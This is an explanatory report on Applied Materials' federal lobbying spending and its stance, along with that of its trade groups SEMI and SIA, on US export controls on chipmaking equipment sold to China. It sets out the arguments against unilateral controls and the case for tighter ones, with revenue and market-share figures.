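# Applied Materials' lobbying and public stance on US chip export controls

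## The company, the export controls and the lobbying money

Applied Materials, based in Santa Clara, California, is one of the world's largest suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Its machines deposit, etch, implant, pattern and inspect material on silicon wafers. Its customers include TSMC, Intel, Samsung and many chipmakers in China. Since 2022 the US government has restricted what Applied may sell and service in China, partly to slow the country's production of chips for artificial intelligence, and the company has lobbied Washington on export control policy. Much of the dispute is about who has to obey the restrictions. A US rule binds Applied immediately, but its Dutch and Japanese competitors can keep selling unless their own governments, or a US rule that applies abroad, stop them.

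### What Applied makes, and how much of it goes to China

A chip factory builds a chip in layers. One machine lays down a thin film of material, another prints a pattern on it with light, another etches away the unwanted parts, and the cycle repeats many times. The Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced printing machines. Applied is strongest in deposition, the step that lays down the film, and also sells machines for many of the other steps. The company claims a part in "virtually every new chip and advanced display in the world" in *Applied Materials, Inc*, its entry in the member directory of SEMI, the global trade association for suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials.

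AI chips require the most precise deposition and etching. They also work beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which take further deposition and etching to build and connect. Applied's machines also matter to the controls because a factory that cannot buy ASML's best lithography machines can still make small features by printing one layer in several passes, with extra deposition and etching between them. A ban on the lithography machines alone therefore tends to raise demand for the kind of tool that Applied sells.

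Applied Materials has benefited greatly from demand for AI chips. *Applied Materials posts record revenue and raises chip equipment outlook* (Tolomia, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $7.91 billion, up 11 percent from a year earlier, and a company forecast that its chip equipment business would grow more than 30 percent in calendar 2026. China accounted for 24 percent of revenue from chip systems and services that quarter, or at most about $1.9 billion, according to a summary of *Applied Materials, Inc. Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In the same summary, China revenue is expected to be flat or slightly higher over calendar 2026. Applied, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment (the US toolmakers, from here on), together booked $19 billion of China revenue in their 2025 fiscal years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research* page.

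### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls, mainly by requiring licences. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. If an item is on the list and the rules for its destination call for a licence, the exporter must apply for one, and BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. When BIS announces in advance that it will presume denial, the requirement works much like a ban.

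Some controls depend on the customer instead of the item. The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with covered US goods. A listing can stop the sale of a machine that the exporter could freely sell to an unlisted factory. However, a listing covers only the named parts of a firm and its named subsidiaries, and some Chinese firms have restructured to avoid it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to develop high-bandwidth memory, was still not on the list in September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking equipment.

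The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 BIS used it against the Chinese electronics company Huawei, and any firm anywhere that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei came under US controls. The rule matters to Applied mostly because Washington could use it to stop a Japanese or Dutch competitor from making a sale that Applied has had to give up. When Washington does not use the rule and the other governments do not act, the US control is unilateral, meaning that other supplier countries still allow the sale.

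BIS can also skip the rulemaking and inform a company by letter that it now needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The letter takes effect immediately and binds only its recipient.

### The controls that reached Applied

The entries below for 2022 to 2024 follow the Congressional Research Service.

- December 2020: BIS puts SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, on the Entity List. Applied later settled a US case over shipments to SMIC.
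- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of certain advanced chips and of the equipment for making them. These controls depend on the technology, so they reach firms that are not on the Entity List.
- October 2023: BIS adds detail to the equipment controls. It also tightens its chip thresholds, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the old ones.
- December 2024: BIS adds 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List and extends the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. New China-wide controls cover high-bandwidth memory and the equipment for advanced packaging, and others cover tools that serve old and new production lines alike.
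- September 2025: the Affiliates Rule extends Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms, a change that Applied expected to cost it sales. BIS suspends the rule in November 2025, for one year.
- April 2026: BIS's parent, the Commerce Department, sends letters to the US toolmakers halting sales to facilities of the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong.

According to a legal review published on Mondaq, the Entity List included more than 1,000 Chinese individuals and organisations by the end of 2025, after more than 120 additions.

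The Hua Hong letters are the most recent and narrowest of these measures. The public details come from a Reuters report of 28 April 2026, which *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) relayed the next day. That paper is from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls. In the week before the report, the Commerce Department wrote to Applied, Lam and KLA and barred them, with immediate effect, from selling equipment to several facilities of Hua Hong and of at least one subsidiary, Huali Microelectronics. Hua Hong is China's second-largest contract chipmaker, after SMIC, and mostly makes less advanced chips. But Reuters had reported in March that it could now produce 7-nanometre chips, a serious step up for a Chinese factory, and it was reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's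 work on AI chips for Huawei.

Neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions when the letters went out. The letters therefore cut off a customer that the Entity List had not restricted, without a public rule on which the industry could comment. FDD could not establish whether other American manufacturers had received letters or whether more Hua Hong facilities would be affected. Its analyst supported the move but wrote that Washington could not fully prevent China from building out its chip factories this way, because ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron had kept servicing machines there or selling to Chinese firms.

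### The lobbying totals

Applied Materials (2026) publishes its federal lobbying spending in a one-page table. The figures come from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles disclosure records held by the Senate. The right-hand column is simple arithmetic on the company's numbers.

| Calendar year | Federal lobbying | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $830,000 | |
| 2019 | $830,000 | 0% |
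| 2020 | $950,000 | +14% |
| 2021 | $1,210,000 | +27% |
| 2022 | $1,910,000 | +58% |
| 2023 | $1,990,000 | +4% |
| 2024 | $2,410,000 | +21% |
| 2025 | $3,340,000 | +39% |

Spending roughly quadrupled from 2018 to 2025, a compound rate of about 22 percent a year, but this somewhat overstates the change because 2018 was a low starting point. According to a 2024 shareholder proposal published by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2024), the company spent $15.12 million on federal lobbying from 2010 to 2022. Subtracting the table's $5.73 million for 2018 to 2022 leaves $9.39 million for 2010 to 2017, or about $1.17 million a year. If the two counts use the same method, spending in 2025 was still a little under three times that earlier average.

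Applied Materials spent $760,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), a data site that republishes lobbying disclosures. This is slightly below its 2025 quarterly average of $835,000. In the second quarter of 2025, when it spent $860,000 (Quiver Quantitative, 2025), the company listed "export control policy" in its disclosure and named no bill. By early 2026 it was naming the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allied countries to match US limits on chipmaking equipment. One quarter can't show whether the bill affected the company's spending. The reports for the next two quarters, due in July and October 2026, will provide more direct evidence.

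KLA appears to spend much less than Applied. A KLA filing for the second quarter of 2025 shows $340,000 (Quiver Quantitative, 2025), about two-fifths of Applied's figure for the same months, and Quiver Quantitative lists another KLA filing of $170,000 for the fourth quarter. These are single filings, not annual totals, and the comparison lacks a figure for Lam, so they are weak evidence for ranking the three companies. KLA's wording is more specific than Applied's and names "export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment".

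None of these sums is large for these companies. Applied's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $28.4 billion, about 8,500 times its federal lobbying spending in calendar 2025.

### What a lobbying disclosure shows and omits

Applied's lobbying reports do not show how much of the $3.34 million went towards export controls. Federal law requires an organisation that employs lobbyists to file a report each quarter. The report gives one spending figure for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Under broad headings such as trade or taxation, it lists the specific issues and bills, the chambers of Congress and agencies that the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names and certain earlier government jobs. The form has no field for whether the organisation supported or opposed a bill, or for how much it spent on each topic.

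Applied lobbies on many subjects besides export controls. Its first-quarter 2026 lobbying entry, as Quiver Quantitative quotes it, includes last year's tax law (the One Big Beautiful Bill Act), China trade policy, tariffs, outbound investment, skilled immigration, forced labour, rare earth minerals and quantum research. Legis1, a site that analyses congressional data, counted 78 in-house disclosures by the company since 2003. Taxation appeared in 77 of them, as did trade, which includes export controls. Federal budgets appeared in 65 and high-skilled immigration in 38.

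The timing of the increases doesn't settle the matter either. Spending rose 58 percent in 2022, but the first broad equipment controls didn't arrive until October of that year, and Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with its large subsidies for chip factories, that summer. In 2025 the company faced a major tax bill and the threat of tariffs on chips as well as the Affiliates Rule. The rule can't explain the high spending in the middle of that year, because it came out a day before the third quarter ended. The company spent $860,000 in the second quarter and, according to Legis1, the same amount in the third. Export controls are probably one reason for the growth, but the filings don't show how much of it they account for.

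An organisation with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expenses, including what it pays outside firms. Each firm also reports that money as income, so adding the two figures together counts it twice. One outside firm, Ricchetti, earned $60,000 from Applied in the first quarter of 2024, according to ProPublica, for work that included US-China relations and their effect on the manufacture of chipmaking equipment. A $60,000 filing for the fourth quarter of 2025, which Quiver Quantitative lists only as Applied Materials lobbying, describes the work in nearly the same words and is probably Ricchetti's as well. The $3.34 million already includes that $60,000.

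Applied has paid Ricchetti $1.2 million since 2020, according to Legis1. Washington Tax and Public Policy Group and Mehlman Consulting have earned about $2.4 million each. The first has worked for the company on tax and trade since 2005, and the second on technology competitiveness and research funding since 2009. Applied hired Continental Strategy in 2025, also for trade and tax.

### Trade associations

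Applied Materials also funds lobbying through its association dues. It lists 31 American trade, business and civic associations for 2025, from the US-China Business Council to the chamber of commerce in Kalispell, Montana. It paid them about $1 million in dues, and the associations designated about 20 percent of that, or roughly $200,000, as lobbying expenditure. These figures exclude sponsorships of conferences and events.

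SEMI, of which Applied has been a member since 1973, is on the list of associations that received $25,000 or more. SEMI (2026) reported $470,000 of its own federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Its entry under trade lists the MATCH Act and several bills on BIS licensing and enforcement, and includes BIS among the agencies contacted. One of SEMI's lobbyists on these issues was formerly a supervisory specialist at BIS. The entry doesn't give SEMI's position on the bills, just as Applied's filings don't give Applied's.

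The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade association of US chip companies, is not on Applied's list. A toolmaker could join SIA, which has a class of corporate membership for companies in the chip supply chain, but that doesn't show that Applied has joined. SIA's statements on export controls are therefore weaker evidence of Applied's views than SEMI's, and even SEMI represents some 3,000 companies with differing interests.

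SIA lobbies on the same legislation. A first-quarter 2026 *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed from SIA's Washington address, lists eight bills connected with chip controls, including the MATCH Act. It also lists an unrelated MATCH Act on job training and hiring. Applied's entry for the same quarter lists the MATCH Act under export control policy, so the company meant the export bill.

### Political gifts and the call for fuller disclosure

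Applied's political action committee, a fund through which employees can give to candidates, is small. Applied Materials (2026) lists $48,500 in federal contributions for 2025, to 21 recipients in both parties, and no state contributions. No gift exceeded $5,000. Nine of the 14 House candidates sat on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law and handles tariffs, while export controls belong mainly to the Foreign Affairs Committee. This pattern is consistent with the company having many policy concerns besides China. The Applied Materials, Inc. Political Action Committee's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that it paid out $14,500 in March 2026 and had $78,566.53 left.

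On 6 January 2025 the company gave $1 million to the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee, about 20 times what its political action committee gave in the whole year. Inaugural gifts are not lobbying expenses, so the $3.34 million does not include this money. The company's list gives the date and amount but no purpose, and nothing in it connects the gift to export controls.

A 2024 shareholder proposal published by ICCR asked the company to report annually on its lobbying policy, each payment for direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying or lobbying through associations it belongs to, the recipient of each payment, its membership in any groups that write model legislation, and how management and the board decide on such payments. The supporting statement argued that federal totals leave out a lot of the company's lobbying spending, including more than $1.5 million in California between 2010 and 2022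 and between €200,000 and €299,999 in Europe in 2022. It also cited press coverage of chipmakers' lobbying over curbs on sales to China. But its main example of a conflict between the company's public positions and its associations' lobbying was climate policy, where Applied supports action and the US Chamber of Commerce had opposed the Paris accord.

ICCR's entry lists the proposal as "Filed" and records no board reply or vote. Applied's 2025 association list provides part of what the proposal asked for by naming the associations and giving the total dues and the share spent on lobbying. It does not give the amount paid to any single association, so shareholders still cannot see how much the company paid SEMI.

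## The case against unilateral controls, as the company and its trade groups make it

Lobbying disclosures do not record which side a company took, but SEMI and SIA have put their views on export controls in writing several times since 2020. They argue that a unilateral control on chipmaking equipment costs American firms sales without keeping the equipment out of China. Applied has said much less in its own name. On earnings calls in 2025 and 2026, its executives told investors that the controls had closed part of the Chinese market to the company and that foreign rivals still sold there. In their prepared remarks, they did not ask Washington to change the rules.

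### The argument in outline

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) made the fullest version of this case in its January 2023 comments to BIS on the October 2022 controls. The summary below also draws on SEMI's documents.

1. Firms outside the United States sell comparable tools, so a Chinese factory that cannot buy from Applied buys from a Japanese, Dutch or Korean supplier, or from a Chinese one.
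2. The American firm loses the revenue and has less money for research, while its rival has more.
3. Customers in other countries begin to avoid American parts and technology, for fear that a US rule will one day hold up their own shipments.
4. China's toolmakers gain customers and practice, and improve faster than they otherwise would.
5. China therefore gets the equipment anyway, and the US lead shrinks.

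Steps 1 to 4 are factual claims, some much easier to check than others. Step 5 is a forecast, and it doesn't necessarily follow from the rest, because a substitute that arrives late or works less well still slows China down.

### Comparable tools abroad

SEMI was making the foreign-availability argument before the 2022 controls existed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required BIS to identify "foundational" technologies essential to national security and to control their export to China. In comments dated 9 November 2020, SEMI said that most chip technology, and chipmaking equipment in particular, should not count as foundational because it was already widely available from foreign suppliers. In January 2021 SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha, sent Gina Raimondo, the incoming Commerce Secretary, a letter with charts of the foreign availability of each major type of equipment and material.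 SEMI reported that buyers could find a competitive alternative to the American product for nearly all of them.

A chart of this kind can show that a Japanese company sells an etching machine, but it is weaker evidence that the machine does the same job as Applied's, with as few defective chips. In Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Brice Hill, told investors he expected China revenue to rise on investment in 28-nanometre logic chips, an older type, where he said Applied had "strong technology differentiation and share". Applied's tools can be better than foreign ones and still be replaceable, since a factory can often manage with its second choice. But the better Applied's tools are than the alternatives, the more a ban hurts the Chinese buyer, and the weaker the argument from foreign availability becomes.

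SIA was more careful about timing. It said in its 2023 comments that unrestricted companies could supply most of the blocked items now "or eventually", and that buyers could replace some American technology overnight but would need many years to replace other kinds. On this account, a unilateral control works at first and then loses its effect. How much that loss matters depends on how long a delay the government wants.

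### Revenue and research

Chip companies spend an unusually large share of their sales on research, and SIA argued in its comments that foreign revenue pays for it. Overseas customers accounted for more than 80 percent of US semiconductor sales, and China for 36 percent of US chip revenue in 2021. These figures cover chips, so they are more relevant to SIA's chipmaking members than to Applied, but SIA also noted that China was the largest market for chipmaking equipment. A year later, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) quoted BIS's own acknowledgment, from December 2023, that export controls might reduce the funds available for corporate research.

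Applied's figures support the claim about lost sales much better than the claim about lost research. In the *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Hill said that trade restrictions had an effect equivalent to about 10 percent of the China market in fiscal 2024 and more than double that in fiscal 2025. These figures measure the business closed to Applied, which would not have won all of it. In fiscal 2025, Applied also raised its research spending by 10 percent and spent $4.9 billion on share buybacks. Hill said in August 2026 that research spending had risen every year since 2012. It might have risen faster without the controls, but given the buybacks, Applied was probably not short of money for research.

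### Buyers who avoid American parts

The foreign direct product rule gives foreign manufacturers a reason to drop American suppliers, because they escape the rule if they stop using American technology. The trade groups call this "designing out".

SIA argued in its 2023 comments that the controls affect far more than the products they cover. It counted nine types of foreign direct product rule in US regulations at the time, and said that only a small group of specialists could understand both the rules and the chip supply chain. As a result, it said, many foreign companies avoided American-branded parts, even those they could lawfully use. SIA thought this psychological effect might often be far larger than the direct effect of the rules. The claim is plausible, but the effect is very hard to measure because a customer who never asks an American firm for a quote leaves no record of a lost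 sale.

Manocha also argued in his 2021 letter, according to the trade publication eeNews Europe, that as American parts disappear from foreign products, the US government loses track of what those products can do and what direction their makers are taking. He said American exporters and their customers also become exposed to retaliation by China, whose Ministry of Commerce had just issued an order to counter foreign laws applied outside their own countries' borders.

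If SIA is right about designing out, that is also a reason not to use the foreign direct product rule to stop backfilling, where rivals take the sales Applied has to give up. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers bound by the rule would have a stronger reason to remove American technology from their machines. SIA's 2024 comments said that such extraterritorial rules increase this risk when the United States applies them alone.

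### China's own toolmakers

SIA's 2024 comments contain the most specific evidence that controls help Chinese toolmakers. They cite a Reuters report that local manufacturers won 47.25 percent of the equipment tenders issued by Chinese chip factories from January to August 2023.

SIA described two ways in which controls could produce this result. First, when US rules stop a company from servicing machines already installed in China, factories that make older chips, which were supposedly not the target, have to replace those machines and may choose Chinese ones. Second, when controls cover only the most advanced tools, a Chinese competitor faces a huge investment for a small number of buyers. Extending the controls to ordinary tools gives it a large market in which American firms can't compete, which makes the investment easier to justify.

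The second mechanism seems economically sound, but the tender figure is weak evidence for it. SIA gave no comparable share from before October 2022, so the figure alone can't show that the controls caused an increase. SIA also noted that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. Market data is needed to tell whether foreign and Chinese suppliers did take Applied's sales.

This step is also in tension with the groups' preferred solution. If Japan and the Netherlands adopted the American controls, Chinese factories would have fewer foreign suppliers, and China's toolmakers would gain an even more protected market. Multilateral controls would address the complaint about backfilling by Japanese and Dutch firms but make backfilling by Chinese firms more likely. The groups can reply that controls should also be narrow, affecting only a few advanced tools.

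### The controls the trade groups would accept

Neither group opposes export controls altogether. SIA wrote in 2023 that it and its members understood the need for targeted controls to protect national security. SEMI's current policy page, *Trade & Export Control*, sets three conditions: controls should be narrow and tied to a specific security concern, applied jointly by the supplier countries, and open to industry comment before they take effect. The October 2022 controls failed to meet at least the last two conditions.

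SIA made more detailed requests, asking BIS to press allied governments to restrict what their citizens and companies could do for certain Chinese customers. It listed the Dutch and Japanese laws that already allowed this. SIA warned that without allied action, the October 2022 rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive". If the allies refused, it wanted BIS to license American sales for civilian use wherever a foreign supplier offered a substitute of similar quality in sufficient quantity. SIA also cited the 2018 Act, which requires the president to seek other governments' cooperation when imposing controls of this type.

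By January 2024 SIA was complaining that the results of allied cooperation fell "well short of the rhetoric", because other governments had adopted similar lists of restricted items but had not matched the American controls on particular customers and uses. It also argued that, in fairness to American firms, when BIS licenses one company's product it should speed up licences for competitors' comparable products. It asked for a public register of licences by product type, since companies otherwise relied on rumour and market research to learn what BIS would approve.

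In 2020, SEMI recommended that BIS use controls on particular customers or uses, rather than on whole technologies, where the narrower controls could address the security concern. SIA complained in 2024 that these were the controls allies had not copied. So narrowing a control, as the industry asks, can leave American firms at a larger disadvantage.

SIA's comments predate both the December 2024 controls and the Affiliates Rule, and the export control text on SEMI's policy page is undated. These sources are good evidence of the groups' general arguments but weaker evidence of what either group wants from a particular bill in 2026.

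SEMI's membership also limits what it can ask for. Multilateral controls would help Applied by taking sales away from Japanese and Dutch companies, and SEMI represents firms from Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. John Cooney, its vice president of global advocacy, described the association, which serves seven regions, as "country neutral". He said SEMI's response to the October 2022 controls passed on members' observations and opinions, and insisted that it did not depart from the association's belief in free trade. SEMI words its policy page with similar care, objecting that unilateral controls harm "companies with operations in the United States", a phrase that covers a Japanese firm with an American factory. Foreign members can readily support narrow controls and prior comment, but their interests diverge from Applied's on the demand for multilateral controls.

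### What Applied has said in its own name

Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, has mostly discussed export controls when explaining sales forecasts. On the August 2025 earnings call, he gave three reasons for expecting lower revenue in the next quarter, according to a transcript. Chinese customers were still absorbing the equipment they had already bought, demand from makers of the most advanced chips was uneven, and the company had a "large backlog of pending export license applications". Applied assumed none would be approved that quarter.

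BIS had paused and resumed processing applications several times in the preceding months without a public explanation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Firm Projects Continued BIS Export Licensing Delays*. In his prepared remarks, Dickerson told investors how the backlog affected the forecast but did not complain about the pauses. Hill also said the company had expected a decline in China after very large shipments in 2023 and 2024, so export controls did not fully explain the decline.

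Dickerson came closest to the trade groups' argument in November 2025. He said in his prepared remarks that several changes in trade rules over the past year had reduced the market open to Applied in China. He also said that foreign rivals were still selling to Chinese companies that Applied could not serve, as S and Chakravarty reported for Reuters. That second point is the premise of the case against unilateral controls. In the reported remarks, however, Dickerson did not say that the controls were failing or that Washington should remove them or extend them to his rivals. He told investors that he did not expect significant changes to the restrictions in 2026, and that Applied was keeping its market share wherever it could still sell. Analysts at Jefferies noted that investors were still debating the market-share claim.

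Some accounts overstated how much access Applied had lost. TrendForce's *Applied Materials Flags a 2026 China Fab Spending Drop* (2025), citing Reuters, reports Dickerson as saying that the company could no longer supply China's memory chip sector or its market for older types of chip. He can only have meant parts of those markets, because China still provided 25 percent of Applied's revenue from chip systems and services that quarter, and the growth that Hill forecast in August 2026 was in 28-nanometre chips, an older type.

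The company said less about controls in 2026, as its sales rose. The main reference to them in Applied Materials' *Q1 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), from February, concerns the company's own compliance. Hill reported a $252.5 million charge for its settlement with BIS and said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without action. In August, Dickerson's prepared remarks did not mention China or export controls. Hill put China at 26 percent of systems and services revenue.

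On the 12 November 2026 call, Dickerson said demand for advanced chips was "much higher than supply", and Hill said shipments to China would probably be under 25 percent of the business in 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Applied Materials Says Chip Demand Remains "Much Higher Than Supply"*). Sales to China could still rise as their share falls, because total sales are growing fast. The AI boom probably explains why the company now says less about controls. Chipmakers elsewhere are ordering equipment as fast as they can build space for it, so losing a Chinese customer matters less than it did in 2025.

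Applied probably agrees with the trade groups' main argument, since it lobbies on export control policy and funds SEMI, but this is an inference from its interests and memberships. The earnings calls show only the narrower point that Applied considers itself shut out of business its competitors can still do.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, which covers majority-owned subsidiaries of firms on the Entity List, is the clearest case in which Applied has given a dollar figure for the cost of a single control. BIS issued it at the end of September 2025 as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into effect before considering public comments. SIA had objected to the same procedure in January 2023.

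On 2 October Applied told investors in a securities filing that the rule would reduce its revenue by about $110 million in the fiscal quarter then under way and by $600 million in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *Applied Materials flags $600 million revenue hit in 2026* (2025). The $600 million was about 2 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue. Applied said the rule would make it harder to export certain products, and to supply certain parts and services to some customers in China, without a licence. A few weeks later it cut about 4 percent of its workforce. Reuters linked the cuts to pressure from export restrictions, while Hill described them as a way to grow more productively.

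The rule did not last long enough to test the rest of the trade groups' argument. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, after about six weeks, and Applied's executives confirmed that this would restore about $600 million of sales for the full fiscal year. The forecast supports the claim that a control can cost an American firm revenue, but it can't show whether Japanese or Chinese suppliers would have taken the business or whether Applied would have cut its research. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Applied's revenue was $3.6 billion higher than a year earlier, six times the loss it had forecast for the whole year.

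The suspension is also poor evidence that the government had accepted the industry's case. It followed talks between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and depended on relations between the two countries. In November 2026, shortly before the suspension was due to end on the 9th, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treated the decision as part of the trade truce. BIS gave no reason in its notice for choosing two months. It also said it had not considered the public comments on the Affiliates Rule in making this decision and would leave them for later rulemaking.

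Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in January 2027. Applied's $600 million estimate covered fiscal 2026, which has ended, so it is only a rough guide to what the rule's return would cost.

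## The case for tighter controls, and what the sales figures show

Supporters of tighter controls accept that controls can reduce an American toolmaker's sales, but they disagree with the trade groups about the consequences. They argue that China would be trying to replace American equipment whatever Washington did, that it cannot yet manage without foreign machines, and that each machine it buys helps it catch up. Part of this dispute can be checked against sales figures, because both sides make claims about who is selling to Chinese factories.

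### Why supporters want tighter controls

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a paper by IAPS, an AI policy research institute. A country that wants to do without foreign suppliers has to master nearly all of those machines, so supporters of tighter controls see equipment as the best place to apply pressure. IAPS credits the equipment controls with significantly setting back China's production of AI chips.

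The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan body set up to investigate threats from the party, published the most detailed sales data in *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025. The committee obtained figures from Applied, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in fiscal 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, and provided 39 percent of their revenue. State-owned firms accounted for 69 percent of the Chinese total.

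The committee argued that China would buy elsewhere or build its own machines if it could. It also found that China's capacity to make advanced processors had grown little since 2020, when the US added SMIC to the Entity List. Forecasts of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 ranged from at most 200,000, the US government's estimate, to 800,000. American companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. Equipment controls can't fully explain the gap, since the highest forecast came from analysts who thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would soon limit Huawei's output.

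The trade groups say that controls push China to build its own tools. Gregory Allen disputed this in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a November 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. RAND, another research organisation, funded the work. Allen pointed out that a 2015 Chinese government roadmap already set targets for replacing foreign equipment, including a 30 percent domestic share of tools for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025. Naura, one of China's two leading toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the broad controls. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment, where the United States had no export controls.

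Allen conceded one part of the industry's case, that controls had increased China's desire for its own chipmaking tools. In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The next year Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory, reportedly began a campaign to remove its American suppliers, involving more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting on fear of future ones. But Allen argued that increasing this desire is different from increasing China's ability to make the tools. The 2022 controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components and expertise.

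Supporters also worry about who is buying. The Select Committee found that SMIC and YMTC, both of which it tied to the Chinese military, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. Two other shared customers, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, belong to the same state investment group as SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that hopes to replace foreign toolmakers. The committee expects these factories to use their foreign machines to help SiCarrier improve its own.

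The committee therefore reaches the opposite conclusion from SIA on how broad the controls should be. SIA argued that extending controls to ordinary tools hands Chinese toolmakers a large protected market. The committee argued that narrow controls help those toolmakers, because a Chinese firm can work on one restricted machine at a time inside a factory that otherwise runs on good foreign equipment. It wants a China-wide licence requirement, with a presumption of denial, for every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size modern factories use. China would then have to replace everything at once, with fewer working factories to test its machines in.

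Which side is right depends mostly on how many Chinese factories could keep running on domestic tools alone. If few could, the committee's argument is more convincing for advanced chips. SIA's argument is stronger for older chips, where Allen's industry sources said Chinese tools were becoming more competitive. The committee's plan also depends on the same ban applying to Japanese and Dutch toolmakers.

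In response to concerns about lost research money, supporters also say that demand for chips is global, so a factory that China can't build will be built elsewhere with much the same machines. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said in October 2022 that customers who chose not to invest in China would "move that investment to where they could do it". Applied's growth in 2026 fits this prediction, although the AI boom would have raised its sales outside China even without controls.

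The committee's mandate is to look for threats from China, and the company data behind its figures are unpublished. It did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law, and all five told it they complied with export controls or had procedures for doing so. Some toolmakers said their China sales jumped because customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This explains the timing, but the machines still went to the factories that worry the committee.

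### Two CSIS studies of the same market

A second CSIS study, published in November 2024, took a much gloomier view of the controls. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argued that US rules were driving Chinese factories towards domestic suppliers and suppliers in third countries such as Japan, and recommended limiting further unilateral controls. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, another American equipment maker, funded the study. The funding links Applied to these arguments in a way its earnings calls don't, but the words and conclusions are the researchers' own.

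Allen worked mainly from company filings for 2016 to 2024, with the last year estimated. He found that the three US toolmakers' combined revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year. ASML and the leading Japanese suppliers also did better in China than elsewhere. He thought the most likely reason was that Chinese factories were stockpiling tools because they feared further controls. If so, some of these sales would otherwise have come in later years.

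Reinsch and colleagues relied on interviews with unnamed companies, press reports and published statistics, mostly from 2022 to early 2024. Several US toolmakers said they had rapidly lost share in Chinese factories to third-country suppliers. One person described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American components and advertising its machines as beyond the reach of US rules. The people who gave these accounts have an interest in looser controls, but they would also know which orders they had lost.

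The statistics in the study are less persuasive. Japanese exports of chipmaking equipment and related tools to China rose 82 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2024, but American firms' sales to China were also growing. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study found that export controls preceded an 8.6 percent fall in revenue at affected US companies, while non-US firms selling to the targeted Chinese customers did better. Reinsch and colleagues gave no separate result for toolmakers. They acknowledged that public data on who had gained and lost market share were scarce, and proposed that the Commerce Department survey the companies.

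The two studies can both be right, because a company in a fast-growing market can sell more every year and still lose share. Allen compared an American company's sales in China with its sales elsewhere, while Reinsch and colleagues examined how it had done against its rivals inside China.

### Who gained

The evidence that Chinese toolmakers gained market share is good, but estimates of their share vary widely. The estimates are all for 2023, except Bernstein's, for which Allen gave no year.

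| Measure of Chinese toolmakers' position at home | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of equipment bought in China, by value | 9.6% | Allen |
| Share of the home market, estimate by the research firm Bernstein | 15% | Allen |
| Share of the home market | 14% | Select Committee |
| Share of tools produced domestically | 40% | Reinsch and colleagues |
| Share of tenders won, January to August | 47% | Reinsch and colleagues |

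The high figures probably count machines or tenders, while the low ones measure value. Counting gives a cheap cleaning tool as much weight as an expensive lithography machine, and China still imports the most expensive machines. Measures by value are therefore a better guide to the revenue foreign suppliers have lost. The Select Committee put the home-market share for 2020 at 6 percent, so it more than doubled in three years. Part of that rise came before the October 2022 controls, and Chinese subsidies would have produced some of it anyway.

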